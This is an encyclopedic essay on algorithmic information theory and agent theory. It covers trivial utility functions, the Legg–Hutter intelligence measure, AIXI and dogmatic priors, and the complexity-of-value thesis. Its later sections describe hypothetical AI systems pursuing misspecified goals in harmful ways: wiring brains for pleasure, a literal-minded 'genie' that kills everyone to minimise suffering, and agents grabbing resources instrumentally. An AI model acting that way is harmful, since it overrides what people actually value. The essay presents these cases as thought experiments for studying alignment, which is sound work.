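# Whether an agent's utility function has a short description, and what definitions of intelligence from algorithmic information theory imply

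## What it means for a utility function to be short

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists, decision theorists and artificial intelligence researchers use such functions to explain and predict choices. If an agent reliably picks the option with the highest number, or the highest number on average, it behaves as a maximiser of that function. There is still dispute over whether the function is a real and compact feature of the agent or a description that an observer can attach to anything. Algorithmic information theory offers a way to make the dispute exact. This branch of mathematics measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so one can ask how long a program must be to specify an agent's utility function.

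### Agents, environments and utilities

In the usual formal model, an agent and an environment take turns. At each time step the agent sends an action and receives an observation, and the history is the record of all actions and observations so far. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard models the environment as a computer program, or as a probability distribution over programs if chance plays a part, and defines a utility function U that assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. A policy π specifies what the agent does after every possible history. A prior is the agent's initial assignment of probabilities to the environments it might be in.

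Suppose a heating controller acts once an hour. It has two actions, on and off, and a thermometer that shows cold, right or hot. Heating moves a cold room to right and a right room to hot. Without heating, a hot room cools to right, a cold room stays cold, and a right room has an even chance of staying right or turning cold. Let U assign 1 to every hour in which the thermometer shows right. The best policy is to switch the heating on when the room is cold and off otherwise. Now suppose the controller's prior gives a one in ten chance to an environment where the wires are crossed, so that "on" stops the heating. The best policy becomes more elaborate, because the controller has to try the switch, watch the thermometer, and reverse the rule if the room responds the wrong way. The best policy depends on both U and the prior, so it changed even though U stayed the same.

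Hibbard writes the general rule out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The value of a history h is

V(h) = U(h) + γ · max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) · V(hao),

where a is the next action, the sum runs over the possible next observations o, and the discount rate γ, a number below 1, makes later utility count for less. An optimal policy always takes the action that attains the maximum. Not every utility function has an optimal policy once discounting goes, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Imagine a function that pays more the later the agent presses a button, and nothing if it never does. Whatever moment the agent picks, a later one would have been better.

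This set-up does not require U to be inside the agent. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), treat the utility function as external to both the agent and the environment. It defines the problem the designer wants solved, and an agent may score well on it without representing it. The controller's circuit, for example, need not encode anything about the hours when the room is right.

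The classical argument that rational agents have utility functions is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities. If those preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of whatever two lotteries have in common, then the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The theorem does not show that any actual agent meets these conditions, and it does not limit what the function rewards or how long its description must be.

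### Description complexity and the Solomonoff prior

Description complexity, K, usually called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of ten thousand 1s has low K because a one-line loop can print it (Grünwald and Vitányi 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand such strings has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. To define K for an object that is not a string, such as a function, Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, first fixes a standard way to code the object as a string. For a utility function U, K(U) is then the length of the shortest program that takes a history and returns its utility.

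Program lengths depend on the universal machine, the reference computer that runs the programs, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every object x, where K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in the two languages. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x. This gives a LISP description of x that is longer than the Java one by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. Swapping the languages gives the bound in the other direction. The theorem requires reference machines that can imitate any other machine with a fixed increase in program length, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) cautions that some universal Turing machines cannot.

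For most purposes the constant C is harmless, because the theory deals with ever longer strings and C becomes negligible relative to their length. A utility function, however, is one fixed object, and Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the complexity of a fixed object can differ by any amount between two machines. Somebody could design a machine with the heating controller's U built in as a one-bit instruction. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly consider it not very meaningful to say only that an object's complexity equals some number. A claim that an agent's utility function is short therefore requires either an ordinary machine, fixed beforehand, or a comparison between two lengths that differ by more than the length of any plausible compiler.

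K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary object and return its complexity. Finding shorter programs gives better upper bounds on K, but no general test shows when the shortest has been found. Producing a short program that computes a utility function therefore proves that the function is short, but the evidence that a function is long is usually just a series of failed attempts to find such a program.

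The Solomonoff prior assigns each string the probability that a universal machine's output starts with that string when the bits of its program are chosen by coin tosses. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits cut a hypothesis's weight about a thousandfold. The total probability of a string x is roughly 2 to the power −K(x). An agent that starts from this prior gives every computable environment some probability and favors the simple ones. Like K, the prior is uncomputable, and its weights depend on which universal machine is used.

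Sterkenburg doubts that the bias towards simplicity deserves as much credit as it usually gets for the success of Solomonoff's predictor. The predictions are guaranteed to converge on any computable pattern because every computable hypothesis receives some weight, and he sees no clear further role for brevity. If he is right, a theorist who cites Solomonoff to justify favouring short utility functions still needs a reason to think that agents' real goals have short descriptions.

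### Three claims about shortness

The statement that utility functions are succinct can mean that U itself has low Kolmogorov complexity. The heating controller's U does, since it returns 1 if the last reading was right and 0 otherwise. A chess player's does too, since the rules of chess and the value of a win fit on a page or two of code. The claim is much stronger for human beings, because it would mean that a program of modest length ranks every possible history of the world as a person would.

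Someone else may mean that the extraction rule is short, that is, the general procedure that takes a description of an agent and returns its utility function. Hutter lists the relevant inequality, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) up to a constant. If f is the rule and x is the description of the agent, K(U) can be slightly larger than the complexity of that description. A short rule applied to a human brain might therefore return a very long utility function.

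In the remaining sense, U is short if stating it describes what the agent does more briefly than listing what it does. A full list for the heating controller needs one entry for each possible sequence of readings, or about 420 billion entries for a single day, while U, the environment and the instruction to maximise take a few lines to state. But the rule "on when cold, off otherwise" is shorter still, so describing the controller by its goal has no advantage. A goal is more useful for describing a perfect chess player. Nobody knows a brief rule that maps positions to best moves without searching ahead, but "win, by these rules, and search every continuation" can be written out in a page or two and describes all of the player's moves, if running time doesn't matter.

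One of these claims can be true while another is false. A person's values might take gigabytes to write down, yet a compact rule might still recover them. An agent might have a one-line goal but pursue it so erratically that knowing the goal hardly helps predict its next move. U alone never determines behaviour, which also depends on the agent's beliefs and how it turns wants into actions. It can be hard to distinguish what an agent wants from how well it pursues it.

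### The trivial utility function

All three claims face a construction that costs almost nothing. Let π be any computable policy that picks one definite action after each history. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

This is a valid utility function on histories, since a history followed by an action is a longer history. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so π is optimal in every environment and under every prior. With ordinary discounting, any policy that departs from π after a history it reaches with positive probability has strictly lower expected utility.

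The shortest programs for the utility function U and the policy π differ in length by at most a constant. A program for U can run the shortest program for π on h, compare the result with the action a, and output 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The added code is the same for every policy, so K(U) ≤ K(π) + c. Conversely, a program for π can use the shortest program for U to try each of the finitely many actions and return the one for which U outputs 1, so K(π) ≤ K(U) + c′.

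For the heating controller, the trivial function assigns 1 to switching the heating on when the room is cold and off otherwise, whatever the thermometer shows next. If the wiring is correct, maximising this function leads to the same behaviour as maximising the original U, which counts hours at the right temperature. If the wires are crossed so that the switch works backwards, a controller that maximises U detects this and adapts, while one that maximises the trivial function keeps pressing "on" in a cold room and still gets the maximum score.

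Any simple policy has a simple trivial utility function, which satisfies the requirement of low K. The wrapper that turns a policy into this function is an extraction rule of a few lines that works on every agent. A program that specifies a goal, a set of beliefs and a method of maximising is also a program for π if it runs to completion, so its length is at least K(π). A description of π that uses the trivial function is longer than K(π) by at most a constant, so no other utility function can shorten the total description by more than a constant.

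### A defence of utility functions, and an argument against inferring goals

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued about the construction in the site's early years. One used it to answer critics who said that humans are too messy for utility functions, or that the function would have to be insanely complex. He said that one can take any computable model of an agent and assign utility 1 to the action the model selects and 0 to all others. The result, he argued, is a utility-based model only slightly longer than the shortest model available. He liked this generality because it provided a common format for comparing a person with a machine.

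One opponent offered a counterexample, a machine with three states that always prefers to move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No ranking of the states explains this, since B would have to rank above A, C above B, and A above C. The defender answered with a function that also depends on the machine's current state. It assigns 1 to B when the machine is in A, to C when it is in B, and to A when it is in C. This works because the function now rewards moves instead of ranking states.

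Other critics objected that one must already know what the agent will do before assigning the utilities, so the model predicts nothing. One compared it to a new file format that stores the same information as an existing one in a few more bytes and has no other advantage. The defender replied that a universal computer can also be made to predict anything, and nobody calls it useless for that reason. That analogy seems weak. A universal computer is useful because of the particular programs people run on it, but the only program inside a trivial utility function is the agent's policy π, so comparing two agents' trivial functions is the same as comparing their policies.

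Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, used the same function for a more modest purpose. He proposed agents that maximise a utility function of their observations instead of a reward signal, and he would have liked to show that all such agents share some characteristic behaviour. He explained that he could not, because any agent can be rewritten in that form.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (December 2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the construction against an argument that machines much cleverer than people would be dangerous. The argument starts from coherence results, according to which an agent that departs from expected utility theory follows a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes certainly worse. People would not be able to spot such lapses in a machine much cleverer than themselves, so they should expect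 it to look like a maximiser of expected utility. Maximisers of slightly wrong utility functions are dangerous, so such a machine seems dangerous too.

Shah objects that describing an agent as maximising a utility function does not constrain its behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximises a trivial utility function. So does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and so does one that follows a fixed table of randomly generated actions. Nobody can exploit these agents, and none of them has goals in any ordinary sense. Shah thinks they need not be stupid either, since he sees no reason in principle why such an agent could not contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on what it does. He grants that nobody would build one, but says this is a fact about builders, whereas the argument he was attacking was supposed to derive goals from intelligence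 alone.

For Shah, whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain an agent's behaviour depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories and the world is deterministic, an observer can rank whichever history the agent chose above the others, and the ranking is automatically transitive. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, the axioms rule out some behaviour, including that of the three-state machine. But such states leave out much that people care about, and Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be confined to them. He makes an important exception for an agent that works by maximising an explicitly represented utility function. Such an agent will probably be goal-directed, because a function someone has managed to write down must be fairly simple.

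Most people who replied accepted the logic but disputed how much it settles. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another LessWrong post, called the argument technically sound but said it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), argued that the coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards goals, even if they do not prove that any given agent has them. Shah's random-table agent is also physically impossible over any long run. For the heating controller, a table covering one week would have about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This objection does not apply to the twitching robot, whose policy is a single line.

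Accepting only utility functions with low K does not fix this, because the robot's trivial function is about as short as a utility function can be and so passes the test. The test may also exclude human beings. A commenter on the 2019 LessWrong post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* raised this objection while looking for a way to admit only "reasonable" functions. He thought a low-complexity requirement would fail because human values are complex. Restricting U to states of the world fails as well, because people care about the past and would prevent old suffering if they could. Requiring U to be comprehensible also fails, since a machine that extrapolated the values of an octopus would have goals that nobody could understand.

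Formal measures of goal-directedness have the same problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy against a stated utility function by how well we can predict the policy's actions if we assume that the agent pursues that function with some degree of reliability. The score therefore depends on which function we state, because a policy's own trivial function would predict it perfectly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) surveys several other definitions, including Vanessa Kosoy's, which uses simplicity priors to penalise a policy for the length of the goal ascribed to it. Every policy maximises some utility function, and can do so with almost no added program length, so attributing a utility function to an agent is informative only if we add some further condition.

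## Intelligence as average success over all computable environments

A robot that only twitches maximises its own trivial utility function, but it would fail at almost any task someone else set it. An observer might therefore assess competence before goals. The best-known measure of competence in algorithmic information theory is from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and they summarised what these had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula based on this definition scores every possible policy on a single scale.

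### From a sentence to a formula

There is no common test if designers build a different goal into each agent. Telling an agent its goal in words would exclude dogs and the many machines that don't understand language. Legg and Hutter took their solution from animal training. The environment sends a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. An environment for the heating controller could send 1 whenever the thermometer shows "right" and 0 otherwise. Another could have the same room and switch but reward a hot room instead. The agent has to work out from the rewards which of the two it is in.

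The timing of rewards matters too. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent averages about 0.9 and the second 0.36. After 1,000 cycles the second is ahead with 0.936. A discount rate would determine which agent scores higher, but it would also limit how far ahead an agent plans. With γ = 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore drop discounting and include only environments whose total reward over all time cannot exceed 1. The agent's score in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the expected total reward of its policy π there.

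The "wide range" consists of all computable environments that meet this condition. These environments may involve chance, because an environment's program only has to compute the probabilities of what the agent will receive. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10, which fits the simple rule 2k. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58.

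Reasoning well does not guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each one, and hands over the note after every yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes automatically, and the questioner shoots him. A dim player who happens to say no survives. The measure gives simpler environments more weight, which is meant to reward the intelligent player's reasoning on average even though it fails here. The weight depends on the simplicity of the environment's program, and a task with a long program can still be easy, since an intricate environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

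As in the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit of program halves the weight. The universal intelligence of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Legg and Hutter use a kind of universal machine for which the weights add up to at most 1. Each V is also at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate a score exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, and practical tests can approximate it by sampling environments.

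### From random agents to AIXI

Some simple agents can be ranked without calculating their scores. An agent that acts at random usually earns little, even in very simple environments. A better agent keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, and nine times out of ten takes the action that looks best. It also ranks above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could do nothing except play one fairly complicated game superbly. The table agent fails when the environment rewards alternating between two actions, because it keeps no record of its last action. An agent that remembers the last two cycles can learn to alternate, and one that also plans two rewards ahead will give up a small reward now for a larger one in the next cycle.

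AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, achieves the maximum score. It uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its prior over environments. As observations and rewards arrive, it shifts probability towards the environments that made them more likely. Before each action, it weights every possible course of future interaction by its probability, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

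No policy can score higher than AIXI on Υ. A weighted sum of a policy's results in separate environments equals its expected result in one environment drawn at random with those weights. Υ(π) is therefore π's expected reward under AIXI's prior, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this quantity. Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. So AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

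AIXI is also uncomputable, and it faces no penalty for using more computation. The AI researcher Pei Wang regards this as a mistake in the whole approach. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, their definition need not mention them, since real agents will run into the limits anyway.

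Researchers still use the scale as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts the Legg–Hutter score as its idealised measure of general intelligence, with AIXI as the endpoint. Human-level and superhuman systems are rough regions on this continuum, so neither needs an exact threshold.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

K and Υ both depend on the universal machine. Suppose only three environments exist, and two agents, A and B, earn the rewards in the table below.

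| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected reward of agent B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| K on the first machine | 3 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| Weight on the first machine | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| K on the second machine | 8 bits | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| Weight on the second machine | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.031, or about 0.119, and B scores about 0.095. On the second machine, A's score drops to about 0.054 and B's rises to about 0.253, even though the agents' behavior and the environments are unchanged.

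This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which bounds the difference in program length, since no length changes by more than 5 bits. But the weights are exponential in length, so a difference of 5 bits can change a weight by a factor of 32. Even with a very compact compiler of 100 bits between two machines, the factor could be about 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change with the machine. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how badly a poor choice of machine can affect both AIXI and the measure. They discount future rewards and allow a slightly wider class of environments, but the idea is the same. They call their main construction the dogmatic prior.

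For any computable policy π, however foolish, we can build a dogmatic prior by adding one environment, ν, to an ordinary universal prior ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. The first time the agent deviates, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of ½ and multiplies all the weights in ξ by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.

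With ε = 0.01, the agent initially assigns ν a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. While it follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so this probability doesn't change. If it deviates, it expects about a 99% chance of no further reward, and a reward of at most 1 otherwise. The expected reward from deviating is therefore below 0.01, so AIXI follows π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

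Suppose π controls the heating in the room described earlier by turning it on and off in alternate hours, ignoring the thermometer. The temperature soon alternates between hot and right, so π earns reward half the time. The sensible rule, on when cold and off otherwise, would keep the room right for two hours out of three. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π never discovers this, because it is almost certain that departing from π even once would end all future reward. Leike and Hutter give a worse example, in which AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half of them.

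They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. If the agent has two actions, every program on the new machine must start with m extra bits, which the machine uses to decide which of the agent's actions to swap for the other. AIXI's prior treats these bits as coin tosses, so as far as AIXI can predict, its actions make no difference to what it will observe. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

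### What "entirely subjective" means

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They mean that it depends on the universal machine, and that nobody has found a principled way to choose one. For any given machine, Υ(π) is a definite number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of π.

Without a fixed machine, almost any ranking of agents is possible. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores within any chosen margin of the maximum on some machine. AIXI built for one machine can score almost 0 on another. This happens if the second machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other first action forever. AIXI can also score badly when the machine used for scoring stays fixed. Some computable policies score close to the minimum, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior for such a policy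 does too.

Solomonoff's predictor is much less vulnerable to the choice of universal machine. On a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on its errors, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If an action looks bad enough under its prior, the agent never takes it and so never collects the evidence that would correct the prior.

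An observer who may choose any utility function can make any policy optimal by choosing the trivial one. The dogmatic prior has a similar effect even when the goal is fixed as reward, because an observer who may choose any universal prior can use it to make any computable policy almost optimal. So requiring an agent to be a rational reward maximiser excludes very little unless one also restricts what it may believe.

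### Natural machines and other replies

Nobody would choose a reference machine with a policy hidden inside it, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. In 2007 Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's own complexity, measured for example by its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would hardly affect the ranking of highly intelligent agents, which is plausible but unproven. A precise definition of "natural" has been hard to find. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

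One could instead admit only machines that have short compilers to and from an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the reference machine. Their estimates of compiler length also suggest that the rule is less effective against the dogmatic prior than against the indifference prior. It is effective against the indifference prior because every program on that machine is more than m bits long. But with ε = 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The compiler in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, ε and π, so it is short when π is a policy as simple as alternating on and off. Somebody who picks a standard programming language in advance is unlikely to end up with a dogmatic prior by accident, but a limit on compiler length does not rule one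 out.

Other researchers have tried to fix the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour, and notes that more exploration eases the problem. One way to explore more is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) similarly argues that Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, converges to AIXI's optimal policy if its classes of environments and policies are rich enough and it explores effectively. Its Legg–Hutter score then converges to the maximum for that class of environments.

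Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever universal machine its designer used. To achieve this, it has to explore by trying actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet the criterion by entering a trap, where the best available policy is simple but earns almost nothing. Even perfect exploration would not change the intelligence measure, so two examiners using different universal machines could still rank the same agents differently.

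*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls Υ "practically uncomputable" and gives up universality by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight that the examiner chooses. People can calculate the resulting scores and see the examiner's judgment, which in Υ is hidden in the choice of machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weighting. Sterkenburg similarly doubts whether brevity explains the success of Solomonoff's predictor. If simple environments are not more likely, there is less reason to give success in them so much more weight. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) accepts that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad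 range of environments, but denies that it forms a linear scale. AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make, and any single score has to trade one off against the other.

Michael Timothy Bennett's *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) traces the subjectivity to AIXI's design, which assumes that an agent thinks in isolation from the environment in which it pursues its goals, as if the mind were a separate substance. Bennett proposes a formalism without this division.

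### No utility function to find

Υ assigns a number to a policy without using the agent's own utility function, because all the rewards come from the environments. Legg and Hutter remark that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, since its task is always to collect reward, and flexible in another sense, since different environments reward different things. "Maximise total reward" is a very short description of a goal, but it is part of the test and applies equally to AIXI, Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random, so it cannot distinguish one agent's goals from another's.

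The weighting also means that even excellent performance at a complicated goal adds almost nothing to an agent's score. An environment's program has to compute the rewards as well as the observations. If one environment's rewards take 1,000 more bits to specify than another's, and everything else is equal, the first environment's weight is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function over histories, including infinite ones, instead of rewards. For an optimal policy to exist, the function has to be continuous, which means roughly that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. The function that assigns more utility the later an agent presses a button is not continuous. An agent that presses after a million hours and an agent that never presses have identical histories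 for a million hours, but very different utilities. The designer supplies the utility function U, which may be as simple or as complex as the designer likes, and the definition does not help an outsider find out what a given agent's U is.

### Capable agents with other goals

A LessWrong contributor objected in 2025 that a score based on reward is a poor measure of intelligence for agents with other goals. It would be silly to call a machine stupid for making few staples if it is extremely good at making paperclips, and the contributor thinks it is equally wrong to call an agent unintelligent because it does not maximise reward.

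Leike and Hutter describe an extreme case in which an agent has the same prior and planning ability as AIXI but tries to minimise its reward. It gets the lowest possible score, although its task is exactly as hard as AIXI's. That score is at least far below chance, which distinguishes the agent from a random one. An agent that ignores reward may score no differently from chance. With a suitably symmetric prior, every environment has a twin of equal weight that sends the same observations but replaces each reward r with 1 − r. The agent acts the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, and its overall score is ½. A random agent also scores ½, so this measure cannot distinguish it from an agent that is brilliant at making paperclips but ignores its rewards.

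*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes predicting the world from steering it. Two minds that are very good at steering will often steer the world to different places, whereas very good predictors will mostly agree because there is only one reality to check their predictions against. A test of steering that fixes the destination in advance therefore measures the agent's goal along with its skill.

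The LessWrong contributor instead proposes calling an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. These are intermediate goals, such as obtaining energy and other resources, that help with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued that most capable agents would pursue them. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both build power stations, and both would score well. The definition includes "tends to" because, as with the man with the $10 notes, an agent with a good strategy and bad luck should still count as intelligent.

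With such a measure, one could compare agents that have the same design and the same intelligence, and look for important remaining differences, which might turn out to look like goals. The contributor prefers to measure intelligence before looking for goals because an agent such as a mouse may have no utility function written down in its brain. It may instead have something like a value function, which assigns each situation a number that already accounts for where the situation leads.

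A world with three states, start, left and right, illustrates how one might get from a value function to a utility function. From start, the action L leads to left and the action R leads to right. Left and right each lead only back to themselves. There are no separate rewards and no discounting, and a state's value has to equal the highest expected value the agent can reach in one step. Left and right can then have any values, say 3 and 7, but the value of start must be the larger of the two, 7. An observer who found the numbers 7, 3 and 7 in the agent's memory could work out that only the values of left and right are free, treat those two as the utility function, and derive the rest. If only the value of right were changed, to 2, the numbers would no longer form a valid value function.

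The method needs access to the agent's internal numbers. An observer who just watches the agent go right can conclude only that it values right at least as much as left. The contributor expects that, even with this access, the free numbers will be harder to identify when the world contains long cycles or endless chains of new states.

The proposal has weaknesses that its author partly concedes. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible, or one that is very impatient, will gather few resources and so would score low however cleverly it acted. The measure still depends on an agent's goals, though less than Υ does. A commenter objected that instrumental goals only make sense over several moves, while a single move, such as answering a mathematics question, can show intelligence. The author thought that cases with many moves matter more, and added that scoring answers by accuracy would make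 a system that gives wrong answers on purpose look unintelligent. There is no formula yet, and writing one would raise the problem of weights again, because it would mean deciding how much each instrumental goal counts. Vanessa Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence, by contrast, is a formal measure for identifying an agent's goal and scoring its competence at the same time.

### Following precedent

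Akira Pyinya has proposed a definition in which utility functions have no place. Under Algorithmic Common Intelligence, or ACI, an intelligent agent does the same thing in new situations as in examples of right action, much as a common-law court follows precedent. Let the string A record the examples and let B be a possible continuation. The probability that B is the right thing to do (R) is

P(R | AB) = M(AB | A),

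where M is the probability, according to Solomonoff's method of prediction, that A continues with B. If A were a log of a householder working the heating by hand, an ACI controller would favour whatever continuation the shortest programs that reproduce the log make most likely.

*Beyond Rewards and Values*, a fuller statement of the idea, presents ACI as an alternative to first learning or writing down a value function and then giving it to an agent like AIXI to maximise. An ACI agent instead infers possible policies directly from experience and acts according to how probable each one is. Pyinya accepts that P(R | AB) plays a role similar to a utility function, but argues that no agent would take extreme measures to maximise it, because B includes everything the agent does and such measures would make B less like the examples.

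ACI depends on a universal machine because M does. It also makes what counts as right depend entirely on the choice of examples. For living things, Pyinya uses survival to select the examples, since every ancestor of a living organism did at least enough right to reproduce. A householder's log has not been filtered this way. If the householder sometimes forgot to turn the heating off, forgetting becomes part of the precedent unless somebody first deletes those hours, which requires knowing what the householder wanted.

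## The view that human values have no short description

According to the complexity-of-value thesis, no short program ranks possible futures as a person would. Someone can state the goal of a warm room in one line, but the same person also wants low bills, a quiet night, friends, interesting work and a fair society. The thesis comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, states it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. On this account, an AI that had to act well without learning anything more from people would need a large amount of data in its utility function.

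Arbital illustrates the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital claims that nobody could encode this list in one page of Python, because each item needs a definition that separates its worthwhile forms from its worthless ones. For example, suppose a programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmer objects, the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation with imaginary friends. Each objection adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier facts.

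Arbital argues against shortening the list of human values by treating freedom, say, as only a means to happiness. A little more freedom may make a person a little happier, but a powerful maximiser of happiness would do better by setting brains permanently to maximum happiness and leaving people no freedom at all. Anyone who recoils from that outcome values freedom for its own sake.

According to Arbital, reasoning about facts has a compact core, unlike human values. Occam's razor, the rule for updating probabilities, and the definition of AIXI each fit in a few lines. The abilities that helped our ancestors find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes later worked for reasoning about planets and rockets. If values have no such core, an AI that judges familiar moral problems well may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

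### Evolution, psychology and failed moral theories

Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism reproduce, but animals do not pursue reproduction as a single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter berries that makes an animal spit them out before they can poison it. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that evolution turned such means to reproduction into emotions that people now have for their own sake. His main example is boredom, which makes people want a steady supply of novelty. Most maximisers would instead explore only as much as their goal required and then repeat the best option they had found. If human drives are separate accidents of this kind, there is no reason to expect one principle to generate them all.

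Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test single moral principles with a thought experiment in which a "Golem Genie" enforces whatever moral theory it is given, literally and forever, throughout the universe. Told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving one intensely pleasant moment. Told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it could rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which is easier than building a utopia. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show that every moral theory fails, and invite readers to try others.

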